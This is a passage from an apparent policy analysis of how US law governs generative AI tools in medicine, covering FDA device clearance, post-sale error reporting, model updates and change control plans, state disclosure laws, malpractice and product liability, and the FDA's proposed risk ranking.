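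The FDA's definition probably explains it. In its 2024 paper, the FDA defines a "GenAI-enabled device" as one in which generative AI is "integral to the device's output or functionality". Fixed rules produce UpDoc's main output, an insulin dose, and the patient can also enter every reading by hand. Under that definition, UpDoc could be the first cleared device with a language model that talks to patients, while the FDA has still not authorised a device that relies on generative AI for its medical output.

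The route to clearance supports this explanation. The FDA had expected a generative device to raise different questions from a predicate without generative AI, yet it found UpDoc substantially equivalent to d-Nav. The public documents describe voice and chat mainly as ways to enter data, but patients can also receive their instructions in the conversation. If the model puts the dose into its own words, a mistake in the wording would reach the patient even if the calculation was correct, so it would be hard to call the model incidental.

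Steptoe concludes that UpDoc succeeded by keeping the model away from the decisions, and expects later companies to gradually give their models more of the decision. Harder cases are already in development. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA has granted breakthrough designation to tools from Aidoc and a subsidiary of Radiology Partners that interpret chest X-rays and draft radiology reports. The designation offers a maker closer contact with the agency and faster review, but not permission to sell. The tools' output would be free text about a diagnosis, so it could not pass through a fixed calculation before reaching the reader.

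Some generative products are also reaching patients under a pilot called TEMPO, which exempts its participants from premarket authorisation while they collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. Real use could plausibly supply the thousands of cases that are hard to collect in a premarket test. But patients encounter the errors before the FDA knows how common they are, so the pilot needs a reliable way to record them.

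### Reporting errors after sale

The FDA's role continues after it clears a device. In its letter to UpDoc, the FDA reminds the company that it must report adverse events under Part 803 of the device regulations. A manufacturer generally has 30 days to report a death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to. It must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and serious injuries to the manufacturer.

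Under Part 806, a company that corrects or withdraws a device to reduce a risk to health generally has to tell the FDA within ten working days. The FDA calls many of these actions recalls, even if nobody sends anything back. For software, a recall usually means an update, sometimes with a warning to users until they install it. The FDA sorts recalls into three classes by level of danger, and Class I is the most serious.

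Suppose UpDoc recorded a patient's blood sugar as 170 instead of 70 and raised the dose, and the patient went to hospital with dangerously low blood sugar. UpDoc would have to report the injury. If it then changed the software to prevent a repeat, it would probably have to report the correction too, and other hospitals that use the app could learn of the fault.

These rules work less well for software that its makers expect to be wrong sometimes. Under Part 803, a malfunction is a failure to meet the device's specifications or to perform as intended. IDx-DR is within its specifications when it misses one case in eight, so a single missed case is not necessarily a malfunction. If a chatbot had an accepted rate of serious errors, its maker could argue the same about any one bad answer. The maker would still have to report a serious injury to which the answer may have contributed, but it might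 never report repeated near misses to the FDA.

Someone has to notice an error before it can be reported. Even then, a clinician who deletes a dangerous sentence from a draft has prevented an injury and has little reason to file a report. The advisory committee wanted automated ways to detect hallucinations and the adverse events that result from them, and a central system for sharing information about faults. Clinicians' deletions would be easy data to collect, since the software already holds both the draft and the edited version.

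None of these duties applies to Non-Device CDS, because Parts 803 and 806 cover devices and Congress excluded this software from the definition of a device. Suppose a reply tool that meets the four criteria drafts a message telling the patient on warfarin that ibuprofen is fine, a busy nurse sends it, and the patient bleeds. Neither the maker nor the hospital has to tell the FDA. The maker can change the prompt that caused the error without telling the FDA or the other hospitals that use the tool.

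The maker of software under enforcement discretion has these duties on paper, but the FDA does not currently enforce them.

To bring Non-Device CDS back under regulation, the Secretary of Health and Human Services would need evidence that serious harm is reasonably likely. The most obvious evidence would be injury reports, which no one has to submit.

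## What happens when the model is updated?

Emory Healthcare's draft-reply tool ran on five OpenAI models in less than two years, and used GPT-4 for about a month. If the tool is Non-Device CDS, nobody had to tell the FDA about any of the changes. If it were a device, its maker would have had to decide each time whether the new model needed a new submission.

### Changes to a device

The maker of a device with 510(k) clearance needs a new clearance before it sells a version with a major change in intended use, or with any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". The maker decides whether a change meets either condition, and the FDA explains how in *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017).

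A maker usually needs no new FDA submission if a change only strengthens cybersecurity or restores the software to its cleared specification. It usually needs one if the change creates a risk of serious harm that existing safeguards don't control, alters a safeguard against such harm, or could significantly affect the device's clinical performance.

A maker that swaps in a better model to get significantly better clinical results will probably need a new 510(k) too. Good test results do not remove this need, because the rule concerns what the change could do. A maker that decides not to submit one must still record the change in its quality system, the procedures and records that FDA inspectors can examine.

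The FDA also tells makers to compare each new version with the one it last cleared, not just the previous one. Otherwise, small changes that are each too minor to need a submission could add up to a device very different from the cleared one.

At Emory, the update to GPT-5.1 brought longer drafts and extra advice. That would be hard to call a minor change in a device that answers patients' questions.

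### Predetermined change control plans

Companies that improve their software every few months dislike this system, and in December 2022 Congress gave them an alternative. Section 515C of the Act (*§ 360e–4* in the U.S. Code) lets a maker submit a plan for future changes together with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make the planned changes without another submission. Covington notes that the FDA had accepted such plans as early as 2020.

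The device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, and a device with 510(k) clearance must remain substantially equivalent to its predicate after they are made. The FDA can require the maker to meet performance standards for each change, update the labelling, and give notice if the device does not work as intended under the plan. Other companies can use only the original version as a predicate, not a later version that the FDA has not reviewed.

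The FDA describes the contents of a plan in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), and the August 2025 version now in force keeps the same three parts:

- The *description of modifications* lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance the maker expects afterwards.
- The *modification protocol* explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the result against pass marks set in advance, and release the update.
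- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. If a change fails its test, the maker may fix the problem and test again, as Baumhardt (2025) points out in *Small Change*. If the maker cannot resolve the failure, it has to record it and keep the old version. A significant change outside the plan generally makes the device "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can then seek to seize it or stop its sale.

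In one of the FDA's examples, software in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its update plan allows the maker to retrain the model to give fewer false alarms, provided it still detects nearly as many real emergencies. After retraining, the maker finds that the software can now predict instability before it starts. The maker needs a new submission to advertise this, because the plan included neither the claim nor a way to test it. Language models often gain abilities that nobody planned for in a particular product, so their makers could face this problem with many updates.

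The larger difficulty is describing the change in advance. In August 2024, when Emory was using GPT-4, no hospital software company could have described GPT-5.1. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) describes this as a tension between plans that cover predefined changes and systems that evolve in ways their makers cannot fully specify.

A maker could instead define the change by a test, and ask the FDA to authorise any successor model that passes. Another of the FDA's examples, software that analyses photographs of skin lesions, works roughly this way. Its maker has a plan that lets it add any smartphone or tablet whose camera meets a minimum specification, if the software performs as well with the new device as before. But a few numbers describe most of what matters about a camera, and the software that reads the photographs stays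 the same. A new language model can change any answer, including answers to questions not in the test. A test-based plan would therefore suit a narrow task, such as recording the blood sugar readings that patients report to UpDoc, better than writing replies.

### Software outside the device rules

None of this applies to Non-Device CDS. The FDA's 2017 guidance on software changes also does not apply to products under enforcement discretion. Makers of either kind of product can replace the model overnight, and the FDA does not require them to test the new one, keep a record or tell anyone.

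An update can still affect the product's legal status. Suppose a tool lists three antibiotics when it runs on one model and tends to name a single drug when it runs on the next. The first version can be Non-Device CDS, while the second is a device, though perhaps one under enforcement discretion. The maker could say it never intended the tool to choose, but that would be less convincing once the maker had read the new model's output and kept selling the product. The FDA would probably learn of the change only if someone complained.

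### From OpenAI to the clinic

The company that develops the model, the cloud provider that hosts it, the record vendor or the hospital can start an update.

OpenAI classes its models as active, deprecated or shut down. A deprecated model still works, but OpenAI has announced its retirement. OpenAI promises to notify affected customers by email and in its documentation. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company told developers on 18 November 2025 that it would withdraw one version of GPT-4o on 17 February 2026, 91 days later, and recommended a GPT-5.1 model as the replacement. An email that developers shared on OpenAI's forum as *Deprecation notice* gave three to six months' notice of another round of shutdowns in 2026.

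These notices go to OpenAI's direct customers. Epic obtained the models through Microsoft's cloud service, and Microsoft sets its own dates. According to an answer on Microsoft's help site, Microsoft Learn, two versions of GPT-4o would retire from standard deployments on 31 March 2026, and requests to a retired model return errors. The tracking service Change Radar reports in *OpenAI API Changes & Updates* that Microsoft would start upgrading such deployments automatically on 9 March. Everyone notices errors, which are disruptive, but after an automatic upgrade the drafts keep coming, and only someone who checks the settings or reads the notices will know that a different model is writing them.

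Epic then decides which model its products use. At least one hospital knew about the changes, since Emory could give the month of each. The hospital can also rewrite the prompt, as Emory did for GPT-5.1, and a new prompt can alter the drafts as much as a new model can. Epic may not learn of such an edit, and OpenAI has no reason to. The clinicians who review the drafts depend on the hospital to tell them, and patients are unlikely to hear about it.

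People who use ChatGPT have even less control. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* reports that the company removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 and GPT-5.1 on 11 March, but kept both available to developers. Emory's clinicians began to receive drafts from GPT-5.1 a month after ChatGPT users lost access to it. The patient on warfarin could have asked ChatGPT the same question twice that spring and received answers from two different models.

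#### What pinning and contracts can do

A software developer can usually request a dated version of a model, such as the GPT-4o of 13 May 2024, instead of the current one. This is called version pinning. It protects the software developer from unannounced replacements until the model's maker or the cloud provider retires that version.

Pinning also covers only the model. The record vendor can still change the prompt, the rules for selecting which notes go into it, or the filters on the output, and any of these changes can affect what the clinician reads.

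Hall Render advises companies to review their contractual rights to audits, version control, notice of updates, help after incidents and plans for a model's withdrawal. A hospital could also ask its vendor to run the old and new versions side by side for a few weeks and to record which version wrote each draft. If someone later finds a dangerous fault in one version, the hospital could identify the drafts that might contain it.

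The FDA recommends that device makers consider whether they can return to an earlier version if an update goes wrong. A company that builds on someone else's model may not be able to do this. If a hospital finds in April that the new model misses emergencies, and the developer shut down the old one in March, the hospital can only change the prompt, try another model or turn the tool off.

### Is the new version better?

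Newer models usually do better on medical tasks, but most published studies of reply and summary tools test a single model once, so they provide little direct evidence about updates. In the study by Cao and colleagues, clinicians rated drafts from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro above Epic's, but the three systems also differed in other ways, so the newer models may not fully explain the higher ratings.

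Other results show that performance can improve or worsen. After the intern's plea, GPT-4 broke the FDA's limits slightly less often in Weissman and colleagues' second experiment than in their first, while Llama-3 broke them much more often. The prompt had changed between the experiments, and the model versions probably had too, so nobody can say which was responsible. A hospital that updates its model and its instructions together also can't tell which change affected performance.

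A new model can also be better in one respect and worse in another. GPT-5.1's extra advice on worsening symptoms could help a patient with a bleed, but it also makes the draft longer, and a nurse with 60 messages to answer may read it less carefully. The FDA expects device makers to check that improving one measure does not worsen another, and to test high-risk groups of patients separately.

#### How many cases it takes

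Suppose the old version writes a harmful reply in 1% of cases and the maker wants to know whether the new version's rate has risen to 2%. The number of cases that reviewers must grade for each version is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The 7.85 sets how reliable the test is. With this value, the test would detect a real rise of that size 80% of the time, and would report a difference between two equally good versions only 5% of the time. For 1% and 2%, the formula gives about 2,300 cases per version.

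| Harmful errors, old version | Harmful errors, new version | Cases per version |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 770 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 1% | 1.5% | 7,700 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 |

Grading 4,600 replies at five minutes each would take one doctor about 380 hours. Testing both versions on the same messages can reduce the work. If the new version repeated all of the old one's errors and made an equal number of new ones, about 800 messages would be enough. If the two versions' errors were unrelated, using the same messages would save almost no work.

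Small increases in the error rate are much harder to detect. Detecting a rise from 1% to 1.2% would take about 43,000 cases per version, and five increases of that size would double the error rate. A maker that compared each version only with the one before would probably miss every increase, which is a good argument for the FDA's rule that makers compare with the version the FDA last cleared.

Clinicians are also unlikely to notice if an update raises the rate of harmful drafts from 1% to 2%. In Stanford's trial, each clinician had drafts available for about 12 messages a week. At that volume, a clinician would meet a harmful draft about once every eight weeks at the 1% rate and once every four at 2%. A hospital as busy as the Stanford clinics would have plenty of data, with 2,300 drafts in less than two weeks, but someone would have to grade them.

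### The FDA's questions about updates

On 18 August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on many of these problems in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The discussion paper is not guidance and changes no policy, and the FDA leaves open whether it would need new legal powers to do what the paper describes. The paper covers only devices, so if Epic's reply tool is Non-Device CDS, the paper would not apply to the tool's next model.

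According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA's request for feedback covers updates by the device maker, continuing evolution of the model, and updates by an outside developer. The possible controls range from a note in the maker's own records to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect, and the FDA asks which changes belong at which level. It also asks how a maker should detect and evaluate an outside developer's changes, for example through contract terms or technical controls.

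#### Repeated tests and drift

Under the FDA's proposal, the maker would repeat a device's pre-sale tests after a change and compare the results with the original baseline. The FDA also asks about repeating the tests at regular intervals, having independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and monitoring for drift. Drift is a gradual change in performance that can happen even when the software stays the same, for instance because patients start sending different kinds of messages.

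Other AI systems might do some of the monitoring, though the FDA notes that someone would have to evaluate those too. An update to the monitoring system could cause an apparent rise in errors.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes a check that the consultancy proposed to the FDA in 2024. The maker would run the same test every night and compare the results, to catch a cloud provider that had changed the model without notice. This would probably detect a replacement, since a different model words its answers differently. But finding out whether the new answers are more dangerous would take far more cases than a nightly test is likely to include.

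#### Confidential files on foundation models

Device makers often know little about the foundation models they build on, so the FDA suggests that model developers could send it information about their models in a confidential master file. With the developer's permission, a device maker could refer to the file in its own submission. Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026) compares this to an arrangement for drugs, in which a gel capsule manufacturer can disclose the capsule's ingredients to the FDA but not to the drug company.

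A file could contain the model's design, the sources of its training data, its known failures, its results for different groups of patients, and a commitment to give notice of updates. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective.

A capsule's formula may stay the same for years, but OpenAI's models change several times a year, so a file describing one could be out of date by the time a reviewer opened it. The device maker would also remain responsible for a component that only the FDA had been able to examine.

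Developers may see little reason to take part. The files would be voluntary, and the FDA asks what would make them useful when developers have "limited incentive to disclose". Innolitics thinks openness could help a developer win customers among device makers. For updates, the commitment to give notice would probably be more useful than the rest of the file, and a device maker with enough bargaining power could get that commitment by contract.

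#### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring after

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a generative device before sale if the maker monitors it more closely afterwards. Innolitics, which sells regulatory and engineering services to device makers, considers this the most important idea in the paper. It argues that a study before sale tests one version on one group of patients, months before launch, and can cost more than a small company can afford. Monitoring can catch failures nobody predicted.

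At Emory, GPT-4o wrote drafts for about 11 months and GPT-4.1 for about eight. Evidence that took a year to collect and review would have described a model the hospital no longer used.

But under this trade, as in the TEMPO pilot, patients would be exposed to errors before anyone had measured how often they occur. Monitoring would suit errors that are fairly common and easy to correct. If an update raised the rate of a fatal error from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, the maker would need more than 20,000 graded cases per version to have a good chance of detecting the increase. A company that already has customers also has less reason to look hard for faults than one that cannot sell until it has shown its product is safe.

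Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that the FDA has offered a similar trade before, in guidance on weighing a device's benefits and risks, but has been reluctant to make it in practice. Lenz thinks the ideas for testing before sale fit the FDA's existing processes, but the monitoring may require new authority. If so, that would be a serious weakness, because the FDA would give up evidence it can already demand in return for monitoring it might not be able to enforce.

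Someone also has to pay for the monitoring, and the FDA asks how makers, clinicians and hospitals should share the work. According to the trade magazine 24x7, the American Hospital Association has urged the agency to focus post-sale monitoring on higher-risk devices and to consider the limited resources of rural hospitals and those that serve many poor patients. Few small hospitals could spare a doctor for 380 hours each time a model changes.

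### The case against reviewing every version

The FDA could avoid the trade-off by reviewing each new version before use, but there is too little time for that to be practical. The FDA took 85 days to clear UpDoc, and OpenAI gave 91 days' notice before it withdrew its version of GPT-4o. If a review took as long as UpDoc's, a device maker that learned of the withdrawal on the day it was announced would have had six days to test the replacement and write a submission. If it missed that deadline, its product would have stopped working.

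Review would also delay updates that improve the model. Suppose the old version writes harmful drafts 2% of the time and the new one 1%. A hospital as busy as the Stanford clinics would produce about 23,000 drafts in 85 days, so waiting that long for the new version would put about 230 more harmful drafts in front of its clinicians. If the rates were reversed, the wait would spare them about 230. Reviewing every version is therefore worthwhile only if updates make the software worse fairly often, or if the rare bad update does very serious damage.

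The industry has won this argument before. In 2011 the FDA issued guidance on when a change to a device needs a new 510(k), and companies objected that submissions would multiply. Congress took the unusual step of withdrawing the guidance by law in 2012 (Sidley, 2017). The Consumer Technology Association (CTA) now asks the FDA to avoid overly restrictive requirements for generative devices, but accepts that features such as drift may need adapted oversight.

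A better rule for devices would depend on what the update changes. The FDA should review an update that gives the software a new purpose or a new kind of user. In its skin lesion example, the agency already requires a new submission when the maker wants to offer the software directly to patients. For a new model that does the same job, the maker could run a test that the FDA had approved in advance, publish the result and switch only if the model passed. This would get better models to patients sooner than a new submission would.

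The test would have to include extra emergencies, and grading the replies would take time. A large record vendor could grade several thousand within 91 days, but a small company might need a contract that guaranteed a longer overlap between the old model and the new one.

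## Who answers for errors in tools the FDA does not review?

Suppose a nurse sends the patient on warfarin a drafted reply that tells her to avoid ibuprofen and offers her a visit next week. The draft does not mention the patient's dark stools, and the nurse does not notice the omission. Two days later the patient is in hospital with a bleeding ulcer. If the tool is Non-Device CDS, nobody has to report this to the FDA. Any protection has to come from the rules for record systems, state law, the courts or the hospital.

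### What record vendors must disclose

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the same government department as the FDA, runs a programme that certifies electronic record systems. The programme is voluntary, but according to the National Law Review more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified systems. ONC's HTI-1 rule, finalised in late 2023, gave vendors until 31 December 2024 to start disclosing facts about any "predictive" decision support in those systems.

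The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) counts 31 source attributes, ONC's term for facts about a tool such as who developed and funded it, what it is for, which uses are out of scope, and what data the developer trained and tested it on. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that users must be able to open a plain-language description of these attributes from within the software.

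ONC's definition seems to cover language models. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes it as technology that supports decision-making, derives relationships from training data, and produces a "prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation, or analysis". Language models certainly derive relationships from training data, but whether they support decisions depends on the output. A draft that advises against ibuprofen supports a decision, while one confirming that the clinic has received a form does not. A summary that only condenses the notes is arguable.

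That definition applies whether or not the software is a device, so HTI-1 can cover tools that the FDA does not review. However, the disclosure would have done little for this patient. A nurse who read the description might have learned that the vendor did not intend the tool for urgent messages, but not that this draft had skipped the last line of the patient's message. The disclosure is more useful to the people who decide whether the hospital should use the tool.

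ONC now proposes to end the disclosure requirements, which it calls the AI "model card". This is one of seven revisions to certification criteria in its proposed rule HTI-5, set out in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, which would also remove 34 of the programme's 60 criteria. According to Reed Smith, ONC cites a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The change would take effect with the final rule, while some others would wait until January 2027, according to ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart*. HTI-5 was still a proposal in August 2026.

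In a February letter about the plan, the California Attorney General (2026) compared model cards to nutrition labels. The comparison is a good one because a label can be useful when few people read it. A hospital pharmacist comparing two products needs the facts in a standard form, even if nurses rarely look at them. Vendors who want the exemption from device rules would still have a reason to publish similar facts, since the FDA recommends them under Criterion 4. But the FDA does not routinely check products that their makers consider exempt.

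Civil rights law also puts a duty on clinicians. According to the American Medical Association, which represents doctors, federal rules under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act require physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from algorithms. This would matter if the reply tool missed danger signs more often when patients wrote in broken English, which a hospital would discover only by testing for it.

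### What states require

Under California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, a clinic that uses generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters must tell them so and explain how to reach a human (Future of Privacy Forum, 2024). The law does not cover messages about scheduling and billing, according to the National Law Review.

The California Legislature (2024) exempted any message that a licensed or certified human provider has read and reviewed, so the nurse's reply needs no disclosure. Nearly all drafted replies, as hospitals now use them, are also exempt, so the duties mainly affect messages sent automatically.

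California's exemption resembles the FDA's Criterion 4, but it depends on whether somebody carried out a review, whereas Criterion 4 depends on whether the maker intends to enable one. If the nurse sent the draft without reading it, the tool would remain Non-Device CDS, but the hospital would arguably have broken California law. This would be difficult to prove because the law does not define a review. Metnick, a health care lawyer, urges clinics to make sure that review does not become a rubber stamp, and notes the concern that the exemption could give patients a false sense of security.

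Someone without a licence might also have sent the reply. Private bodies certify many medical assistants, and it is unclear whether this makes them "certified" providers under AB 3030. Clinics that break the law risk fines and action against their licences, and the Medical Board of California (2024) says it has jurisdiction over violations by physicians.

Texas went further in 2025 with Senate Bill 1188, which lets practitioners use AI to recommend a diagnosis or treatment from a patient's record but requires them to review the records it creates and tell the patient they used AI. Unlike in California, a review does not remove the duty to disclose. It is debatable whether an AI-drafted reply about ibuprofen counts as recommending treatment from a patient's record. Illinois restricted AI in a single field that year, barring it from conducting therapy but letting licensed therapists use it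 for administrative and supplementary work.

Utah has allowed AI to act with less supervision. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot with Doctronic, whose software renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. Under the plan, doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs. The software would then issue renewals itself and refer doubtful cases to a doctor. By the calculation used earlier for clean test cases, 250 renewals without a serious error would show only that the rate of serious errors was probably below 1.2%. Doctronic also took out malpractice insurance that covers the software, so it is at least clear who would pay.

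Utah ran the pilot through a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which a state relaxes its own rules for a limited trial, but a state cannot waive federal device law. ATA Action, the lobbying arm of the American Telemedicine Association, wants the FDA and the states to run sandboxes together. *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (Pennic, 2026) reports the group's argument that regulators should compare AI with the care a patient would realistically get, which in some rural areas means a six-month wait or no care. That argument is strong for renewing a blood pressure drug that a patient has taken for years, but weaker for the warfarin message, because this patient already had a nurse to read it.

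### Who can the patient sue?

To win a malpractice case, the patient would have to show that the nurse owed her a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonably careful colleague, and so caused her injury. The duty is easy to establish because the nurse was answering her medical question. The patient's lawyer would then argue that a careful nurse who read the whole message would have phoned the same day. The fact that software wrote the draft would not be a defence. The hospital might reply that the ulcer was already bleeding and that the patient would have needed treatment anyway, so she would have to show that the two-day delay made things worse.

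Hospitals generally answer for their employees' negligence. The hospital might also be negligent itself if it switched the tool on without testing it, or gave the nurse far more messages than anyone could read properly.

The experiments on automation bias could help the nurse, because the law requires reasonable care, not perfection. If most careful colleagues would have missed the stools after reading a fluent draft, she may not have been negligent. But this argument is awkward for her hospital, because it would be admitting that its staff could not reliably check the drafts it gave them.

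The patient could also sue the vendor under product liability law, claiming that the tool was defectively designed or came without adequate warnings. The vendor's two main defenses would be that courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product, and that a nurse read the draft before it went out and could have corrected it.

Neither answer is certain to succeed. In *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022), a federal appeals court revived a suit over a man who suffered brain damage after an operation. His lawyers blamed the design of the record system's ordering screen for a failure in the oxygen monitoring that a doctor had ordered. Cerner, the vendor, faced a possible trial even though clinicians had operated the screen. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character Technologies over a chatbot that a teenager had used before his suicide, but only where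 the claims concerned the app's design and not the ideas it expressed. The pending suit by the Florida man who blames ChatGPT for his late treatment would be a weaker guide to cases about drafted replies, because no clinician reviewed the software's answers before he read them.

FDA review can protect a maker in court. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law bars most state product liability claims over devices with premarket approval. Devices with 510(k) clearance get much less protection, and software that is not a device gets none from this rule. A vendor that stays outside the device rules therefore gives up a possible defence, but only a small one, because a reply tool would be unlikely to need premarket approval.

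The patient may never learn that software was involved. If the nurse reviewed the reply, California law does not require anyone to tell the patient, so she might sue the nurse and the hospital without knowing there was a vendor. Her lawyer could demand the records of the message, but they would help only if the hospital had kept the original draft.

A vendor can ask a hospital to accept an indemnification clause, a contract term that requires the hospital to cover the vendor's legal losses. The hospital may then have to pay even if a court blames the vendor. McGuireWoods advises health care providers to review their vendor contracts and malpractice cover, and to decide how they will document human oversight.

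### What hospitals test for themselves

Some hospitals, such as Duke, do a lot of their own testing. In a 2023 national survey that Paige Nong and colleagues analysed in *Health Affairs* in 2025, about 65% of hospitals used predictive models, such as scores for the risk of deterioration. Of those, 61% had tested the models for accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals with higher operating margins were more likely to test.

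These figures probably overstate how well hospitals check reply tools. A hospital can compare a risk score with what happened to the patient, but a clinician has to grade free text. The survey also asked whether hospitals tested their models, and a single test at installation would show little about a model the vendor had since changed.

There is still a good reason to test locally. At the FDA's 2024 advisory meeting, Peter Elkin of the University at Buffalo argued that local governance probably mattered more than national, "because value sets are often local", RAPS reported. Local routines matter too, since a reply tool that is safe where nurses phone every patient who mentions an alarming symptom may be unsafe where nobody makes those calls.

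A hospital could check for the warfarin problem by having its nurses write 50 messages, each with a danger sign in the last line. After every update, they could run the messages through the tool and see whether each draft told the patient to get help that day. A tool that missed one sign in five would almost certainly miss at least one of the 50. If all 50 drafts were correct, the hospital could conclude only that the miss rate was probably below 6%, but a small hospital could repeat the test in an afternoon.

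### Doctors against developers

Comments on the FDA's discussion paper were due in October 2026, and the agency received more than 500, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing health care providers asked the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them.

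On 29 October, the AMA extended the argument to liability in court. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) describes its framework, which divides liability among physicians, developers and health systems and criticises vendors' indemnification clauses. The AMA had already told the government in 2025 that fear of liability made doctors hesitate to adopt AI, and that the law should limit their liability for its errors. By mid-November, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) was reporting that doctors wanted such protection.

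Industry groups want the FDA to give more weight to the clinician's role. In its October comments, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers and foundation model developers, asked the FDA to judge a product's risk by the whole path from its output to a clinical decision, including whether a human reviews the output and how qualified that person is. Under this approach, a tool would count as less risky if a nurse reviewed every draft, and the FDA would presumably require less of its maker. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports that device companies opposed new monitoring requirements in an earlier round of comments and considered the current controls sufficient.

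Each side has a point about who can prevent the error. The nurse, unlike the vendor, can phone the patient, and the hospital may have rewritten the prompt without telling the vendor. But a vendor with hundreds of customers could see a pattern of harmful drafts that a nurse who meets one every few weeks cannot.

Completely shielding either the hospital or the vendor from liability would be a mistake, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a hospital sends 100,000 drafted replies a year and one in 10,000 leads to an injury that costs $300,000, or $3 million in total. Spending 30 more seconds reading each reply would take about 830 hours, or $50,000 at $60 an hour. Preventing just one of the ten injuries would save six times that, so the hospital and its staff should still have a reason to read carefully. If 100 similar hospitals had the same fault, the injuries would cost $300 million,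 and the vendor might be able to fix it by changing one prompt.

The October comments may not affect this patient's case, because the FDA's paper covers only devices. In comments on an earlier FDA request, 24x7 reports, the American Hospital Association wanted new monitoring standards to leave out non-device decision support and administrative AI. A hospital that wants the vendor of such a tool to share the cost of a harmful draft would have to negotiate that in the contract.

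## What rules have been proposed for generative AI?

In its August 2026 discussion paper, which has 30 pages and 26 questions, the FDA covers updates and also suggests ways to rank generative devices by risk and to test them before sale. The FDA says the way physicians train and qualify inspired the testing idea.

None of this is policy yet. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the responses will inform future guidance, which may take a long time. Covington notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that the key guidance came years later. In the meantime the agency made policy through the devices it authorised, and it may do the same for generative AI.

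### Two questions about risk

The FDA would rank a generative function by how far it directs or takes action, and by how bad the result would be if someone relied on a wrong output. The first scale has four levels, which Innolitics describes with the FDA's examples:

1. The software gives information without directing anyone, such as a cardiovascular risk score.
2. It gives information that directs action, such as a pointed push to seek emergency care.
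3. It acts under a clinician's supervision.
4. It acts entirely on its own.

The second scale runs from limited to severe. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low. Advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care or how to adjust an insulin dose ranks high, although it too is only information. Software that independently prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below software that independently starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

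The FDA would expect more evidence for functions that rank higher on the two scales combined. Using a language model would not by itself raise a function's ranking.

The proposal includes severity of harm, which is a change of approach because the four criteria for decision support do not. Neither includes the likelihood of harm, although ISO 14971, the risk management standard that device makers follow, defines risk as a combination of severity and probability. Leaving out likelihood is defensible, because the ranking decides how much testing a maker must do, and nobody knows the error rate before the tests.

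### Where the hospital tools would fall

The FDA's published examples do not include draft replies or record summaries. The classifications below, for the patient on warfarin and the woman in hospital with pneumonia, are therefore inferences from the examples it does give.

| Function | How far it directs or acts | If the output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Draft reply confirming that a form arrived | Does not direct | Limited |
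| Draft reply to the warfarin message | Directs action, through a nurse | Severe, unless the nurse catches it |
| Summary that condenses the pneumonia notes | Does not direct | Moderate to severe, depending on what it omits |
| Summary that says the patient may be deteriorating | Close to directing action | Severe |
| Chatbot explaining a term in a visit note | Does not direct | Usually limited |
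| Chatbot answering the warfarin message | Directs action | Severe, and the patient cannot check it |

The draft reply is hard to place on the first scale. A nurse has to send it, so it only informs her. But the software has written the whole reply, and approving finished work looks a lot like supervising an action. If a hospital let drafts go out automatically unless a nurse objected within an hour, the tool would clearly move up a level.

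The summary example shows a weakness in the scale. A summary that leaves out the falling oxygen level doesn't tell anyone to do anything, but it may lead the evening doctor to move on to the next patient. Goodman, Yi and Morgan made the same point about selection in 2024. The FDA could still demand strong evidence for such a tool because of the possible harm, but a maker could argue that text without advice belongs near the bottom of the scale.

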